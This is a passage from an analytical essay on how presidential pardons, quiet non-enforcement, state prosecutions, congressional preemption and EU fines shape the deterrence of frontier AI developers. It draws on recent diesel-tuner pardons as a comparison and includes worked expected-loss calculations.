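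Non-enforcement is also less visible than a pardon. A president usually issues a pardon in public and can expect criticism for it. When officials quietly close an investigation they never announced, there may be nobody to object. An administration that wants to protect an AI company without attracting attention may therefore find civil enforcement more convenient than criminal enforcement followed by a pardon.

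### Who can undo each sanction

| Sanction | Who can forgive it | Who else can prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crime | The president | The Justice Department, by not charging or by dropping the case |
| State crime | The governor, in some states only after conviction or with others' approval | State prosecutors; Congress, by overriding the state law |
| Federal civil penalty | The agency concerned, where the law allows; the president's own power is disputed | The agency or Justice Department, by not suing or by settling cheaply |
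| State civil penalty | Nobody by pardon in California or New York | The state attorney general, by not suing or by settling; Congress, by overriding the state law |
| Private damages | The victim, by settling or waiving the claim | Congress or a state legislature, by limiting liability |
| EU fine | Nobody by pardon | The European Commission, by amending its decision; the EU's Court of Justice, on appeal |

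For deterrence, it often matters more whether a sanction is federal than whether it is criminal. A state crime with a $1 billion fine would keep its expected value of $50 million however friendly the developer was with the president. State officials have political interests too, since most attorneys general have to win elections and a governor may be reluctant to upset a major employer. But a developer would have to win over several governments to escape every American sanction. If it had a 40 per cent chance of winning over the president and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of winning over California, it would have only a 16 per cent chance of escaping both governments' sanctions.

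The president can still pressure the officials who impose EU fines. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened to open a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. A developer might hope that such threats would make the Commission more cautious, even if they didn't change past decisions.

Congress could remove much of this protection by preempting state law. A developer that faces both the $1 billion federal fine and the $600 million state penalty, with a 40 per cent chance of a pardon for the federal fine, expects to lose $30 million from each, or $60 million in total. If Congress replaces the state penalty with an identical federal one, and there is a 40 per cent chance that officials will abandon it, the total expected loss falls to $48 million. For a developer that is certain of the president's protection, the expected loss falls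 from $30 million to zero.

Preemption could affect pending cases too. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products and ordered courts to dismiss such pending suits. New York City lost its case against the industry as a result. A similar law for AI could end Bonta's suit against OpenAI without any court deciding whether his allegations were true.

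A president has less power to do this alone. According to AP, the memo on vehicle repairs that Trump signed in June 2026 would supersede the California air regulator's ability to evaluate aftermarket parts. But a memo cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Claims of dishonesty may survive even a successful challenge to a state's safety rules. In *Key Compliance Insights From Calif.'s Volvo Diesel Deal*, Montoya (2026) separates California's claim that a manufacturer concealed how its engines worked from the dispute over whether the state may set an emission standard. If Congress displaced only state rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, Bonta might still be able to argue that OpenAI misled the public.

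Federal standards and state enforcement can also coexist. Congress lets state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal law on children's online privacy, and could do the same for frontier AI. A president who opposed a case would then have to persuade the state to drop it.

### Clemency as a correction

Some prosecutions are too harsh, and the emissions cases include plausible examples. Lake was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for disabling the emissions controls on at least 344 trucks. The engine maker Cummins, which the government accused of building defeat devices into its engines for Ram trucks, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.7 billion in civil penalties and was not convicted of a crime. SEMA, the trade association for car-parts companies, called the criminal penalties "overly harsh", saying civil enforcement already dealt with the violations (Jacobs, 2026, *Feds Won't Pursue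 Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore*). In AI, a junior engineer could similarly go to prison for falsifying a test while the company that had pressed for the result paid a fine.

The White House's reasons for the July pardons are weaker. An official told Fox News Digital that the recipients had broken rules no longer in effect, the Spokesman-Review reports. But tampering with emissions controls remained illegal, and the Justice Department had promised to keep enforcing the ban with civil penalties. Trump blamed the Biden administration for the prosecutions, although most of the investigations and convictions took place at least partly under Trump, according to *President Trump Pardons 9 More Diesel Tuners Convicted Of Violating The Clean Air Act* (Hughes, 2026). He can't blame Biden for the prosecution of Tim Leiweke, an entertainment executive he also pardoned, though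 that prosecution may still have been unjust. Trump's own Justice Department had charged Leiweke with rigging the bidding for an arena, according to The Independent's *Trump pardons entertainment executive charged by president's own Justice Department*.

Clemency that corrects wrongful convictions can strengthen deterrence. Suppose a careless executive has a 5 per cent chance of conviction, a careful one has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly convicted, and each would give up $40 million to avoid the sentence. Being careful then saves an executive an expected $1.6 million. If presidents pardon 80 per cent of the innocent and none of the guilty, it saves $1.92 million. If they instead pardon 40 per cent of everyone convicted, it saves only $960,000, because the guilty are pardoned as often as the innocent. Pardons for allies and donors are likely to have an effect closer to that of pardoning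 the guilty and innocent alike, since whether an executive has friends in the White House has little to do with whether they were careful.

Liz Oyer, a former U.S. pardon attorney, told Gizmodo that the Justice Department's traditional guidelines normally required applicants to serve their sentence and then wait five years. By then an offender has already suffered most of the punishment, so the prospect of a pardon hardly weakens deterrence. But this wait would be cruel to an innocent person, so a president who wanted to correct mistakes would have to make exceptions.

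Clemency can also protect against political prosecution, but only after the president behind the prosecution leaves office. A president could have an AI executive prosecuted for criticising the government or for refusing to let the military use a model, and a vaguely worded safety crime would make that easier. The same president would control pardons, so the executive could be freed only by a successor, perhaps years later. Until then, the executive would have to rely on a jury and the high standard of proof in a criminal trial. A company facing a politically motivated civil penalty would have less protection.
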